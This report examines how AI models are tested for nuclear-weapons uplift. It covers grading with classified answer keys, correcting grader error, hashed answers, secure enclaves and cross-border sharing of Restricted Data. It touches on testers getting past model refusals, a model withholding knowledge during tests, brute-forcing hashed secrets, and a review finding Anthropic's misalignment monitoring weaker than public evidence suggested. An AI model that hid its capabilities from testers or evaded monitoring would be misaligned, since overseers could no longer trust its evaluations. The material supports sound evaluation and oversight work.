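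The first three rows largely follow the presumptions in Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations. For example, officials presume that the properties of uranium and plutonium at normal temperature and pressure are open, but not their properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion.

Within material production, judging answers about enrichment is more likely to require Restricted Data than judging answers about reprocessing. Officials presume that reprocessing technology is unclassified unless it reveals secret production rates or inventories, but they do not presume the same of enrichment technology. A chemical engineer from the civilian industry could grade many answers about reprocessing, but an equally good engineer without a clearance would soon run out of published answers about enrichment.

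For procurement and planning, the relevant secrets concern the weaknesses of nuclear facilities rather than weapons data. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises workshops that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The forum concluded that testers could avoid the problem of classified weapons data by studying the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities instead. But it acknowledged that much of the critical information about a facility's weaknesses is sensitive or classified, and that companies struggle to design good tests without it.

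Among other things, the experts worried that a model could work out the layout of a sensitive site by combining scattered public information. Only the site's operators and regulators, who know the real building, can judge whether such a layout is right, though anyone can judge whether it looks plausible. Testers could avoid relying on them by inventing a facility and writing the answer key themselves, although an invented site may lack the complications of a real one.

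The boundary is easiest to miss in simulation. Allison and Herzog observe that high-performance computer simulation, once exclusive to advanced nuclear states, is becoming more accessible. An uncleared programmer can do what engineers call verification, which means testing whether a model's code solves its equations correctly by running it on problems with known solutions. Validation means finding out whether the equations and their input data describe the real object, which for a nuclear weapon requires measurements of nuclear explosions.

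### Experiments that outsiders cannot run

In most fields, someone who doubts an answer can test it. A security researcher can run attack code on a spare computer to see whether it works. Biologists can run similar tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners attempt laboratory tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. They checked whether a participant had assembled a piece of DNA correctly by having it sequenced and comparing the result with the intended design, so they did not have to rely on an expert's opinion.

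A private physicist has no equivalent test for a nuclear weapon design. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and its weapons laboratories hold the records and have used them to validate their computer codes. A cleared expert can therefore put an unfamiliar design into a code that colleagues have compared with real explosions, as well as draw on classified knowledge. Livermore's staff used such a code when they found errors in the Nth Country physicists' figures.

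Outsiders can't use the public record in the same way. Officials presume that the date, place and yield range of a US test are unclassified, and the regulation gives "20-150 kilotons" as an example of a range. A program could predict 30 kilotons for a test that produced 140 and still agree with that range. The government has released exact yields for some early tests, but to run the comparison an outsider would also need each device's detailed design, which is secret.

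Secrecy alone would be a weaker barrier, because scientists often rediscover secret results by repeating the experiment. In weapon design, they can redo the theoretical work but can't make the measurement that would show where the theory is wrong.

How much test data matters depends on who wants the weapon. A state that needs a reliable warhead for a missile has to predict its performance closely, and only people with test data can judge whether a model's prediction is good. A terrorist group might be satisfied with any nuclear explosion, which is easier to predict from open physics. Even the laboratories' codes are less reliable for designs unlike any the government has tested.

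### How marking errors hide progress

Graders who make mistakes can still produce a useful score if somebody knows how often they are wrong. Suppose that uncleared graders accept 70 percent of correct answers (their sensitivity) and reject 80 percent of wrong ones (their specificity). The numbers in this example are invented. The apparent rate is the share of all answers that the graders accept.

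If a model answers 30 percent of questions correctly, the graders accept 21 correct answers and 14 wrong ones out of every 100, so the model appears to be right 35 percent of the time. If a later version answers 60 percent correctly, the graders accept 42 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so it appears to be right 50 percent of the time. The measured improvement is 15 points, although the real improvement is 30.

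The errors make the weaker model look better than it is and the stronger one look worse. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study of language models as graders, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the true score at which the two kinds of error cancel. For the graders in this example, that score is 40 percent. These graders would give a perfect model only 70 percent, because they reject 30 percent of correct answers. A developer that had promised to add safeguards when its model scored 75 percent would probably never have to add them.

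A standard formula reverses the distortion:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.35 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.50, or 30 percent, for the first model and 0.30 / 0.50, or 60 percent, for the second. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

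Using the formula requires measuring the graders' two error rates, usually by giving the graders a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that a trusted expert has already marked. If the right marks depend on Restricted Data, that expert needs a security clearance. The correction therefore reduces the work for cleared experts but does not remove the need for them.

The corrected score is also less precise than a score from perfect graders. Suppose the graders mark 200 answers from the first model, and the calibration set contains another 200, half of them correct. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95 percent interval of about 12 to 48 percent around the corrected score of 30 percent. With perfect graders marking the first model's 200 answers, the interval would be about 24 to 36 percent.

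### When the correction fails

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the graders separate right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for perfect graders and 0 for graders who accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. When it is near 0, small errors in the apparent rate cause large errors in the corrected rate. At 0.1, for example, an error of one percentage point becomes an error of ten. The denominator could easily be near 0 for uncleared graders on questions that depend on a secret detail.

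The correction can also mislead when the graders' error rates change from one model to the next. Suppose a new version is still right 30 percent of the time but writes more persuasively, so the graders reject 60 percent of its wrong answers instead of 80 percent. They now accept 49 of every 100 answers. The old correction converts this to a true rate of 58 percent, nearly double the actual rate, even though the model has not improved.

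The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the new version is right 60 percent of the time, partly because it produces correct results that nobody has published. The graders don't recognise these answers as correct, so their sensitivity falls from 70 to 50 percent. They accept 38 of every 100 answers, and the old correction converts this to an estimated accuracy of 36 percent. The model's accuracy has doubled, but the test shows a rise of only six points.

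*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured shifts of this kind. Two large language models graded answers from two smaller ones, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark. On biology questions, one grader's value for sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 with Qwen's answers and 0.09 with Gemma's. The other grader's values were 0.53 and 0.18. In one comparison that used the same correction for both models, the corrected scores put the worse model ahead with high confidence.

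The gaps were much smaller on mathematics questions, perhaps because a grader can check the working. Human physicists might also grade more consistently than language models. But the same arithmetic applies to both, and weapon design is more like biology than mathematics, because graders cannot work out every answer.

Fiedler recommends measuring the graders' errors separately for each model before trusting a comparison. In a nuclear test, cleared experts would have to mark a new sample whenever a developer released a substantially different model, because an uncleared panel working alone could not rely on a calibration done for an earlier one.

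Even when the correction works, it fixes only the total and does not identify which answers are right. A panel could be excellent on 95 questions and guess on the five that depend on secret data, and its average error rates would still look good.

### What a clearance cannot supply

Secret data can show that a model's answer is correct, but not what a person would have managed without the model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, half the beginners had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and half had only the internet. After eight weeks, 69 percent of the people with models had grown human cells to the required standard, but so had 55 percent of those with only the internet. About 5 percent of the people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those without.

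So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, marking the models' answers could not have told an expert how the internet group would do. Such trials are rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with one, a study of biological weapons planning with 8 to 10 people in each group.

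Specialists are also poor at predicting how beginners will fail. Subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 27 percent of the people with models and 12 percent of those without would complete the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. Both figures were far too high. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. The beginners found it easier than predicted, but did much worse than expected at assembling DNA and producing the virus.

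Those experts could have graded the models' biology correctly and still misjudged how the people would perform. A weapon designer may also misjudge where an amateur would get stuck. The designer knows the obstacles a professional laboratory meets after its staff have mastered the basics, but an amateur may never get that far.

Getting a model's best work out of it is also a separate skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners up to 13 hours to solve hard biology problems at a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Yet the models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, so the beginners were not getting the best help the models could give. A weapons scientist with little practice at prompting could have the same trouble.

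OpenAI's *Deep research* system card acknowledges that specialists in testing face this problem too. OpenAI treated its results as a lower bound on the system's abilities, because better prompting, further training or additional software might bring out more.

The results of the two biology studies need not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues scored answers on a screen, whereas Hong and colleagues counted successes in a laboratory. A nuclear test that scores only written answers, even if experts mark them, resembles the study by Zhang and colleagues, which found the larger effect.

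Zhang and colleagues also warn that the field is nearing a point where "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate" the models' performance. If that happens in nuclear physics, a cleared expert's opinion will lose some of its value, but test records and validated codes will still be useful because they do not depend on anyone recognising a good idea.

### Attackers cannot check the answers either

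A cleared marker who scores a model at 30 percent knows which 30 of its 100 answers are right, but a would-be builder does not. Suppose the builder knows exactly as much as the uncleared graders in the earlier example. The builder would accept 35 of the first model's 100 answers, 14 of them wrong, and would reject 9 correct answers. With the later model, the builder would accept 50 answers, 8 of them wrong. The share of accepted answers that were right would rise from 60 percent to 84 percent.

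The difference between accuracy and usefulness grows when testers ask the same question many times. If a model is right on 20 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is about an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten answers will be right. A tester with the answer key could fairly record that the model can produce the answer, but an attacker would have ten answers, several of them contradictory, and no key to identify the right one.

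The government bases its secrecy rules on the assumption that knowing which answers to trust is valuable. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) allows cleared staff to collect published articles on nuclear weapons, but not to limit a collection to articles that contain classified information. Everything in such a collection would already be public, but anyone who obtained it would learn which articles to believe. For the same reason, a chatbot that gives an attacker one correct secret among four convincing errors helps less than a leaked laboratory report containing the same secret.

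A state can check a model's advice far more thoroughly than a small group can. It can test a suggestion in experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and discard it if it fails, so even an unreliable model may save it time. In Hong and colleagues' trial, beginners with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to choose the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question.

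How easy an error is to spot also depends on the task. A would-be smuggler can look up a customs rule, and a program that crashes has an obvious fault, but a flawed nuclear design can look right until someone detonates a device built from it.

A correct answer can still be harmful when its reader can't confirm it, because a group willing to accept a high risk of failure may act on it anyway. Models may also become better at helping users check answers, by finding errors in their own work or writing a simulation to test it, and an accuracy score would not measure that help.

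Testers could measure it by adding a stage in which volunteers choose the answers they would act on. Cleared experts would then mark only those answers, so the score would reflect both the quality of the model's answers and the user's ability to recognise good ones. For questions about weapon design, however, the volunteers would also need clearances, as the Livermore physicists did, which would make it hard to recruit people who resemble amateurs.

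### How much of the argument survives

The first premise of the case for cleared experts was that the most important correct answers are secret. This is true for detailed weapon design, the validation of weapon simulations and the critical details of enrichment, but false for nearly all basic physics and for radiological devices.

Uncleared markers can recognise a sound approach, and a calibration set can correct their average score. The second premise, that they cannot tell a correct response from a convincing wrong one, is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it holds for individual answers that depend on a secret detail. A tester who needs to know whether a particular design would work, or whether a model has revealed a particular secret, has to ask someone with access to Restricted Data.

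The third premise is the weakest. Cleared experts know which details delayed professional weapons programmes. That knowledge is useful for judging what would help a state, but it is a poor guide to what would help an amateur. The biology trials suggest that testers have to learn what helps amateurs by watching them work and including a comparison group.

The fourth premise, that only the government and the people it authorises may hold the data, is a matter of law and still holds wherever an answer might be Restricted Data. It does not give the government a special role in testing whether a model can help with radiological devices, smuggling or published physics. A developer could run those tests with its own prompting specialists and experts who need no clearance. It would need cleared markers for tests on weapon design, weapon simulation and the details of enrichment, and would need them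 again for each major new model.

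## How outsiders could check a classified result

If cleared experts have to mark some of the answers, everyone else needs a reason to trust their marks. Scientists usually check a result by repeating the test or by examining how others ran it. Outsiders can do neither with the classified tests of Claude, because the NNSA kept the questions, the marking and the scores secret. Outsiders could do some of this without seeing weapons data if the agency disclosed more about its methods or let others examine its work.

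### What total secrecy hides

If a second team gave the same questions to the same model and got a very different score, readers would know that the result depended on who asked the questions or marked the answers. Outsiders cannot repeat a secret test, so they cannot tell whether a score came from an unusually strict marker.

Weak elicitation is also hard to notice. Suppose a skilled team could get a model to answer 60 percent of the questions, but a hurried team gets it to answer only 20 percent. The hurried team could honestly report the low score, and readers of a one-line summary wouldn't know the team had rushed. When a test is public, outsiders can expose this mistake by trying harder and getting a better score. The classified setting may also limit what a model can do, since a model on a computer cut off from outside networks presumably can't search the web, while an attacker's copy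 could.

Comparing models requires testing them with the same questions, the same marking rules and similar effort. The NNSA has announced tests of only one company's models. Even for those, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet worried the testers more than Claude 3 Sonnet had.

Secrecy also hides the testers' mistakes. In the virus-making trial, the researchers published experts' forecasts alongside the results, so readers can see that the experts greatly overestimated the beginners. If the NNSA mistakenly called a model harmless, the error might never come to light, because very few people try to build a nuclear weapon. The agency could measure its own errors by mixing in answers of known quality and counting how often its graders misjudged them, but this would help outsiders only if it published the count.

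Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that if evaluators gave only an overall verdict, it would be very hard to tell a good investigation from a bad one, and companies could get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, and she accepts that some evidence has to stay private. In one recent investigation, METR described its methods but did not release its prompts. Developers can't replace the NNSA with a friendlier evaluator, but outsiders have just as little basis for judging the agency's competence.

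### What the testers could publish

Correct answers that are Restricted Data have to stay secret, as do the model's responses and some of the questions. Much of the rest of a test contains no information about how a weapon works.

| Part of the test | Could the NNSA publish it? | What outsiders would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and model responses | Only on published science | Whether the marking was right |
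| Questions | Some, mainly on published science | Whether the tasks resemble real work |
| Number of questions in each broad area | Probably | How precise the scores are |
| Number of testers, their fields and their hours | Yes | How hard they tried |
| Model version, tools, and safeguards on or off | Yes | Which product the result applies to |
| Marking rules | Mostly, without the secret examples | What counted as a dangerous answer |
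| Agreement between graders | Yes | How consistent the marking was |
| Confidence in the conclusion | Yes | How far to rely on it |

Some of these details can reverse the meaning of a result. A model that scores 5 percent with its safeguards on may know the answers but refuse to give them. If it scores the same when skilled testers run it with the safeguards off, it probably doesn't know them.

The number of questions matters because small tests are imprecise. A score of 20 percent on 30 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 39 percent. With the same score on 300 questions, the range narrows to about 16 to 25 percent.

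Agreement between graders needs careful reporting. Two graders who each call 90 percent of answers harmless would agree on 82 percent of them by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the graders agree on 85 percent of answers, *κ* is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reporting only the 85 percent figure would be accurate but very misleading. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the graders are right, because colleagues from the same laboratory may make the same mistake.

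Overall scores are more sensitive than the number of testers, but they are sometimes safe to release. For example, Anthropic published three percentages from the classifier test in which NNSA staff had checked the labels.

A number is also harder to misread than a phrase. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". A reader could reasonably have taken that to mean 1.3. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

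When evidence must be left out of a public report, a reviewer can still tell readers how much it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A cleared reviewer of a test of AI for nuclear risk could write a similar statement so that readers know how much they are taking on trust.

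### Details that could help an attacker

The case against publishing everything is serious. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information "could be useful to malicious actors" and that some is commercially sensitive. It therefore prefers to let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

Scores on narrow topics in a nuclear test would show someone trying to build a weapon which model to consult about each problem and which models to distrust. A description of how testers got past a model's refusals would help other people do the same. The questions alone could reveal which problems weapons scientists consider difficult.

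These are good reasons to withhold both test questions about weapon design and scores on narrow topics, but they hardly apply to the number of testers or the version of the model. The time testers needed to get past the safeguards is a harder case. Publishing a short time would encourage attackers, but the public would also learn that the safeguards were poor. The developer could fix the weakness and then let the agency publish the figure.

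Withholding a result can also reveal information. If the NNSA published reassuring results for five models and nothing for a sixth, readers would suspect that the sixth had done something alarming. The agency would give away less if it reported on every model in the same format and decided what to include before seeing the results.

### What METR found in Anthropic's private report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) provides some evidence that private access can change a reviewer's view. The three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had concluded that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

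Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

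METR had much more private data for its November review of another part of the same report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Neither review was about weapons, and two reviews of one company are a small sample. But in both, the reviewers accepted the main conclusion and still found a problem with some of the support for it. Someone who sees only a summary, as Anthropic does with the NNSA's results, has little chance of finding such a problem.

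In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", but this would not help much in checking the nuclear tests, because the NNSA kept its detailed results from Anthropic's own employees. A reviewer would have to get the evidence from the NNSA and would need a clearance to read it.

### Cleared reviewers outside the testing agency

Such reviewers could come from federally funded research and development centres, which are research organisations that the government pays for and that universities, nonprofits or companies run. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using them to check the classified cyber tests that Executive Order 14409 set up. She objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors.

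Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint qualified centres as third-party assessors. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services after an outside assessment. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money.

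For nuclear tests, the choice of centre would need more care. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the NNSA's main weapons laboratories, are themselves federally funded centres. The national laboratories took part in the tests of Claude, so a review by the same staff would add little. A laboratory that had no part in a test could review it, or the government could give a centre with a different sponsor access to Restricted Data. Reviewers at such a centre would be more independent but might know less about weapons.

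Reviewers should do more than read the testers' report. They could mark a random sample of answers without seeing the original marks. If they marked 60 answers and agreed with the testers on all of them, the rate of disagreement across all the answers would probably be below 5 percent. They could also spend a week trying to get better answers from the model, which would show whether the testers had underestimated its abilities.

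The public would still have to trust people with clearances, and the reviewers would still depend on government money. But a serious mistake would go unnoticed only if two groups missed it, and the second would have a professional reason to look for it.

### Hashed answers

Cryptography might let outsiders run part of the test themselves. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions but releasing its answers only as hashes. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that anyone can calculate from the text but that is impractical to turn back into it. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing the passwords themselves.

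Bricman had subjects such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare in mind. His method has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers, mixing the question into each hash so that attackers can't reuse a ready-made table of common answers.
2. An organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts hash their own answers and return them, leaving out any they are unsure of.
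3. The organiser discards questions that too few experts answered or on which the hashes differ.
4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions and hashes. Anyone can now hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

The organiser can check that the experts agree without learning any of the answers. That would be useful in this field, where most potential organisers have no security clearance.

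The method works only for questions with one exact answer, such as a number or a standard name, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. It could not check an explanation of why a design would fail. However, numbers and standard names are easier to guess than explanations.

To discourage guessing, Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function and describes settings that allow about one guess a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. If an answer is a number with two significant figures and the attacker knows its order of magnitude, there are only 90 possibilities, so finding it would take at most an hour and a half. Trying every term in a list of 100,000 technical terms would take 69 days on one core, but less than two hours on 1,000 cores.

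A language model makes guessing much faster by suggesting the likeliest answers first. An attacker normally can't tell which of the model's many guesses is right, but a matching hash would identify it. That would confirm the secret, which Department of Energy staff are forbidden to do.

Bricman acknowledges this weakness but replies that a hash only has to make the search hard enough to be unattractive, and that a model that finds the answer in a few attempts already contained part of it. This reasoning may be acceptable for some hazardous biology, but it is a weak argument for publishing hashes of Restricted Data. His method also can't detect information that a model contains but withholds during the test.

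He considers a version that would keep more secret by revealing only how many answers were right. An attacker could defeat it by changing one answer and running the test again, because a lower total would show that the original answer was correct.

### Open questions with a secret calibration

A cleared panel could avoid that attack by choosing for itself what to check and never accepting requests. Uncleared specialists would write questions on published science that require the same skills as weapons work, then mark the models' answers. The cleared panel would give the same models a secret test and publish only how closely the open scores predicted the secret ones. It could also re-mark a sample of the open answers and publish the graders' error rates, which anyone could use in the correction formula for imperfect marking. Nobody appears to have tried this with nuclear questions.

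Developers could then run the open test on each new model within days and consult the cleared panel less often. Other specialists could examine and debate the open test's questions.

The relationship between the two tests could break down as models improve. Suppose three models score 30, 45 and 60 percent on the open questions, and 5, 8 and 12 percent on the secret ones. A straight line through those results predicts about 15 percent on the secret test for a model that scores 75 percent on the open one. If the new model has begun to work out unpublished information, its real score might be 40 percent. The prediction would then be worst for the most capable model, which testers most need to assess. Developers could also weaken the relationship by training their models on the open questions, even by accident.

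Even an error rate can reveal classified information. If the cleared panel reported that the open graders had made no mistakes, it would confirm every mark in its sample. To avoid this, the panel would need to use large samples and report rounded figures, such as "more than 90 percent".

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner. It can also produce a signed record of the software it is running, which people elsewhere can check. A developer could put its model in an enclave and a tester could add the secret questions, and neither would see the other's contribution.

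*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. A researcher wrote the test using dummy data. Anthropic and the institute then read and approved the code, and the enclave ran it and sent the result to the researcher.

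The process took 28 minutes, but the transfer and calculation took only 71 seconds. The organisations spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. Reaching agreement would probably take much longer for a real secret test. Trask and colleagues also hadn't hidden the model's architecture, and they warned that larger systems might leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

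Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 and used real confidential material. The evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that the method could become particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' data.

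With an enclave, the NNSA could test a company's newest model without taking possession of the weights, and the company would learn nothing from the questions. The signed record would show which model and program had run. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluators need to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. An approved program could do both inside an enclave without copying the weights out.

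A program can mark multiple-choice answers against a secret key, but cleared experts would still have to mark longer responses. Red-teaming would also be slow if both sides had to approve every new piece of code, because red-teamers constantly change their approach. And the Department of Energy would have to trust the enclave's hardware with Restricted Data, even though researchers have broken earlier kinds of secure hardware. The department could reduce that risk by keeping the machine in its own building.

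An enclave also doesn't show the public whether the questions were any good. It protects the two parties' secrets from each other but gives no one else access to them.

### What warhead verification can prove

Arms control inspectors have a similar problem, since they may need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how it works. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that measures the secret details but shows the inspector only a simple result. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that such barriers make inspection systems more complex and are hard to certify. The host has to trust that the device won't reveal the secret details, and the inspector has to trust that its result is correct.

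*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a method for verifying warheads without measuring the secret information. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, an idea from 1980s cryptography in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector sends neutrons through two objects, a trusted reference warhead and the item under test. An array of detectors behind each object counts the neutrons that pass through. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that adding the reference warhead's expected count gives the same total at every detector. If the warhead would add 300 counts at one spot and 700 at another, the host loads 700 at the first and 300 at the second, so both finish at 1,000. A genuine item also produces the same total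 everywhere, apart from random noise, so the inspector learns nothing about its design, while a fake produces a visible pattern in the totals.

A dishonest host could load one array to suit the fake. To counter this, the inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which object, so the host has a one in two chance of going undetected in each round. The chance of going undetected through all five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after the first round and 95 percent after the fifth.

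Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) use the term "template matching" for a method that proves a test item matches a reference item. Inspectors still need some other reason to believe that the reference item is a real warhead. They might pick a warhead from a missile on active duty as the reference, because a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence.

An AI test has no equivalent template for danger, because experts must judge how much an answer would help a particular group, and two honest experts may disagree. A proof could show that the NNSA had applied its marking rules exactly, even if the rules were bad.

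Cryptography could still help show that the test had stayed the same. Before testing a model, the NNSA could publish one hash of its file of questions, answers and marking rules, with a long string of random characters added. Attackers couldn't guess the contents piece by piece, as they could with Bricman's separately hashed answers, because only the entire file and the random string would produce a match. A cleared reviewer could later hash the file and confirm that the agency had not changed the test after seeing the results, or made it easier for one company. The reviewer would still have to read the questions to judge whether the test was good.

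## What foreign governments and evaluators can check

Anyone who reviews the NNSA's test files needs permission from the US government. Even the highest British clearance does not entitle a weapons physicist to see US Restricted Data, and an American with a Q clearance could go to prison for showing it to a regulator in Brussels. Governments share this data only under formal agreements, so a foreign reviewer's access depends on what their country has signed, however well qualified they are.

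### When the United States can share Restricted Data

Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations*, the US government must settle the terms, duration and scope of nuclear cooperation with another country before it begins. The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* includes the rules on what the government may share, and for what purposes:

- civilian work, such as reactors, safety and the production of nuclear material, but not weapon design
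- joint defence, which includes judging how enemies could use atomic weapons
- improving the partner's own nuclear weapons, if it has already made "substantial progress" in developing them
- controlling weapons and fissile material, verifying a treaty, or setting international standards for classifying nuclear data

For every purpose except civilian work, the President must also find that sharing the data will promote US security without unreasonable risk. Congress added the last group in 1994. AI is not on the list, so officials who wanted to share the answers to a chatbot test would have to do so under one of the listed purposes.

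Reclassifying the data as Formerly Restricted Data, the less restrictive in-between category, would not avoid the problem, because the U.S. Code also requires an agreement before another nation can receive it.

The main example is the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement between the United States and Britain. It is the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The two governments have amended it ten times, and in 2024 they removed the last of its expiry dates.

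### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty rules out

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), prohibits the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also prohibits them from assisting "in any way" a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them.

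The second promise is the one that matters for AI tests. A complete answer key on weapon design would help a country build a weapon, whatever the reason for sharing it. A statement that a model had passed or failed would be almost no help. Graded examples of a model's answers fall in between, and a cautious government would probably withhold them.

The treaty recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The ban on assistance therefore also covers help to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, although all four have nuclear weapons.

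The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not stop the United States from sharing weapons data with Britain. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* nevertheless argues that the two countries' indefinite commitment to collaborate violates the treaty. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* points out that the agreement does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them.

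### Britain's position

Britain is the foreign country best placed to check an American result. Its weapons laboratory at Aldermaston has its own designs and test records, so British specialists could grade many answers without American help. The government also has an AI Security Institute with about 100 staff, some from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The industry body techUK (2025) noted that the institute tests both open-source and proprietary models.

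AISI's published research agenda lists cyber, chemical and biological risks but not nuclear ones. But the institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its work, so it may be testing models for nuclear risk in secret.

The Mutual Defence Agreement would probably allow the NNSA to give Britain much more than the summary it gives Anthropic. The amended text, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, lists support for "nuclear threat reduction capabilities" as a purpose of sharing. The U.S. Department of Energy says this work includes keeping nuclear material from non-state actors and countering terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. A test of whether a chatbot could help terrorists fits that description well.

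British testers would still face several restrictions on American data:

- They could not pass it to another country or an international organisation without US authorisation.
- Both governments would have to review anything they wanted to publish that drew on it.
- They could use it only for defence planning, unless the agreement specifically authorised something else. Advising a company on its chatbot might therefore need American consent.
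- They would have no guarantee that it was accurate or complete, because the agreement expressly excludes one.

The last restriction matters if testers use the data as a reference standard. British specialists would need to check American answers against their own knowledge, which would also make their review more independent.

The United States can also decide to share less. Between 1963 and 1971, while Britain was not testing nuclear weapons, the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters", according to a memo quoted in *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024). In the 1980s, British officials still worried that the Americans might end the cooperation.

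### Other states, with and without weapons

France, Russia and China have weapons laboratories and records of their own nuclear tests, so they can write a secret answer key without US help. India, Pakistan and North Korea have less data to check a model's predictions against because they have tested far fewer devices, and Israel has never acknowledged a test.

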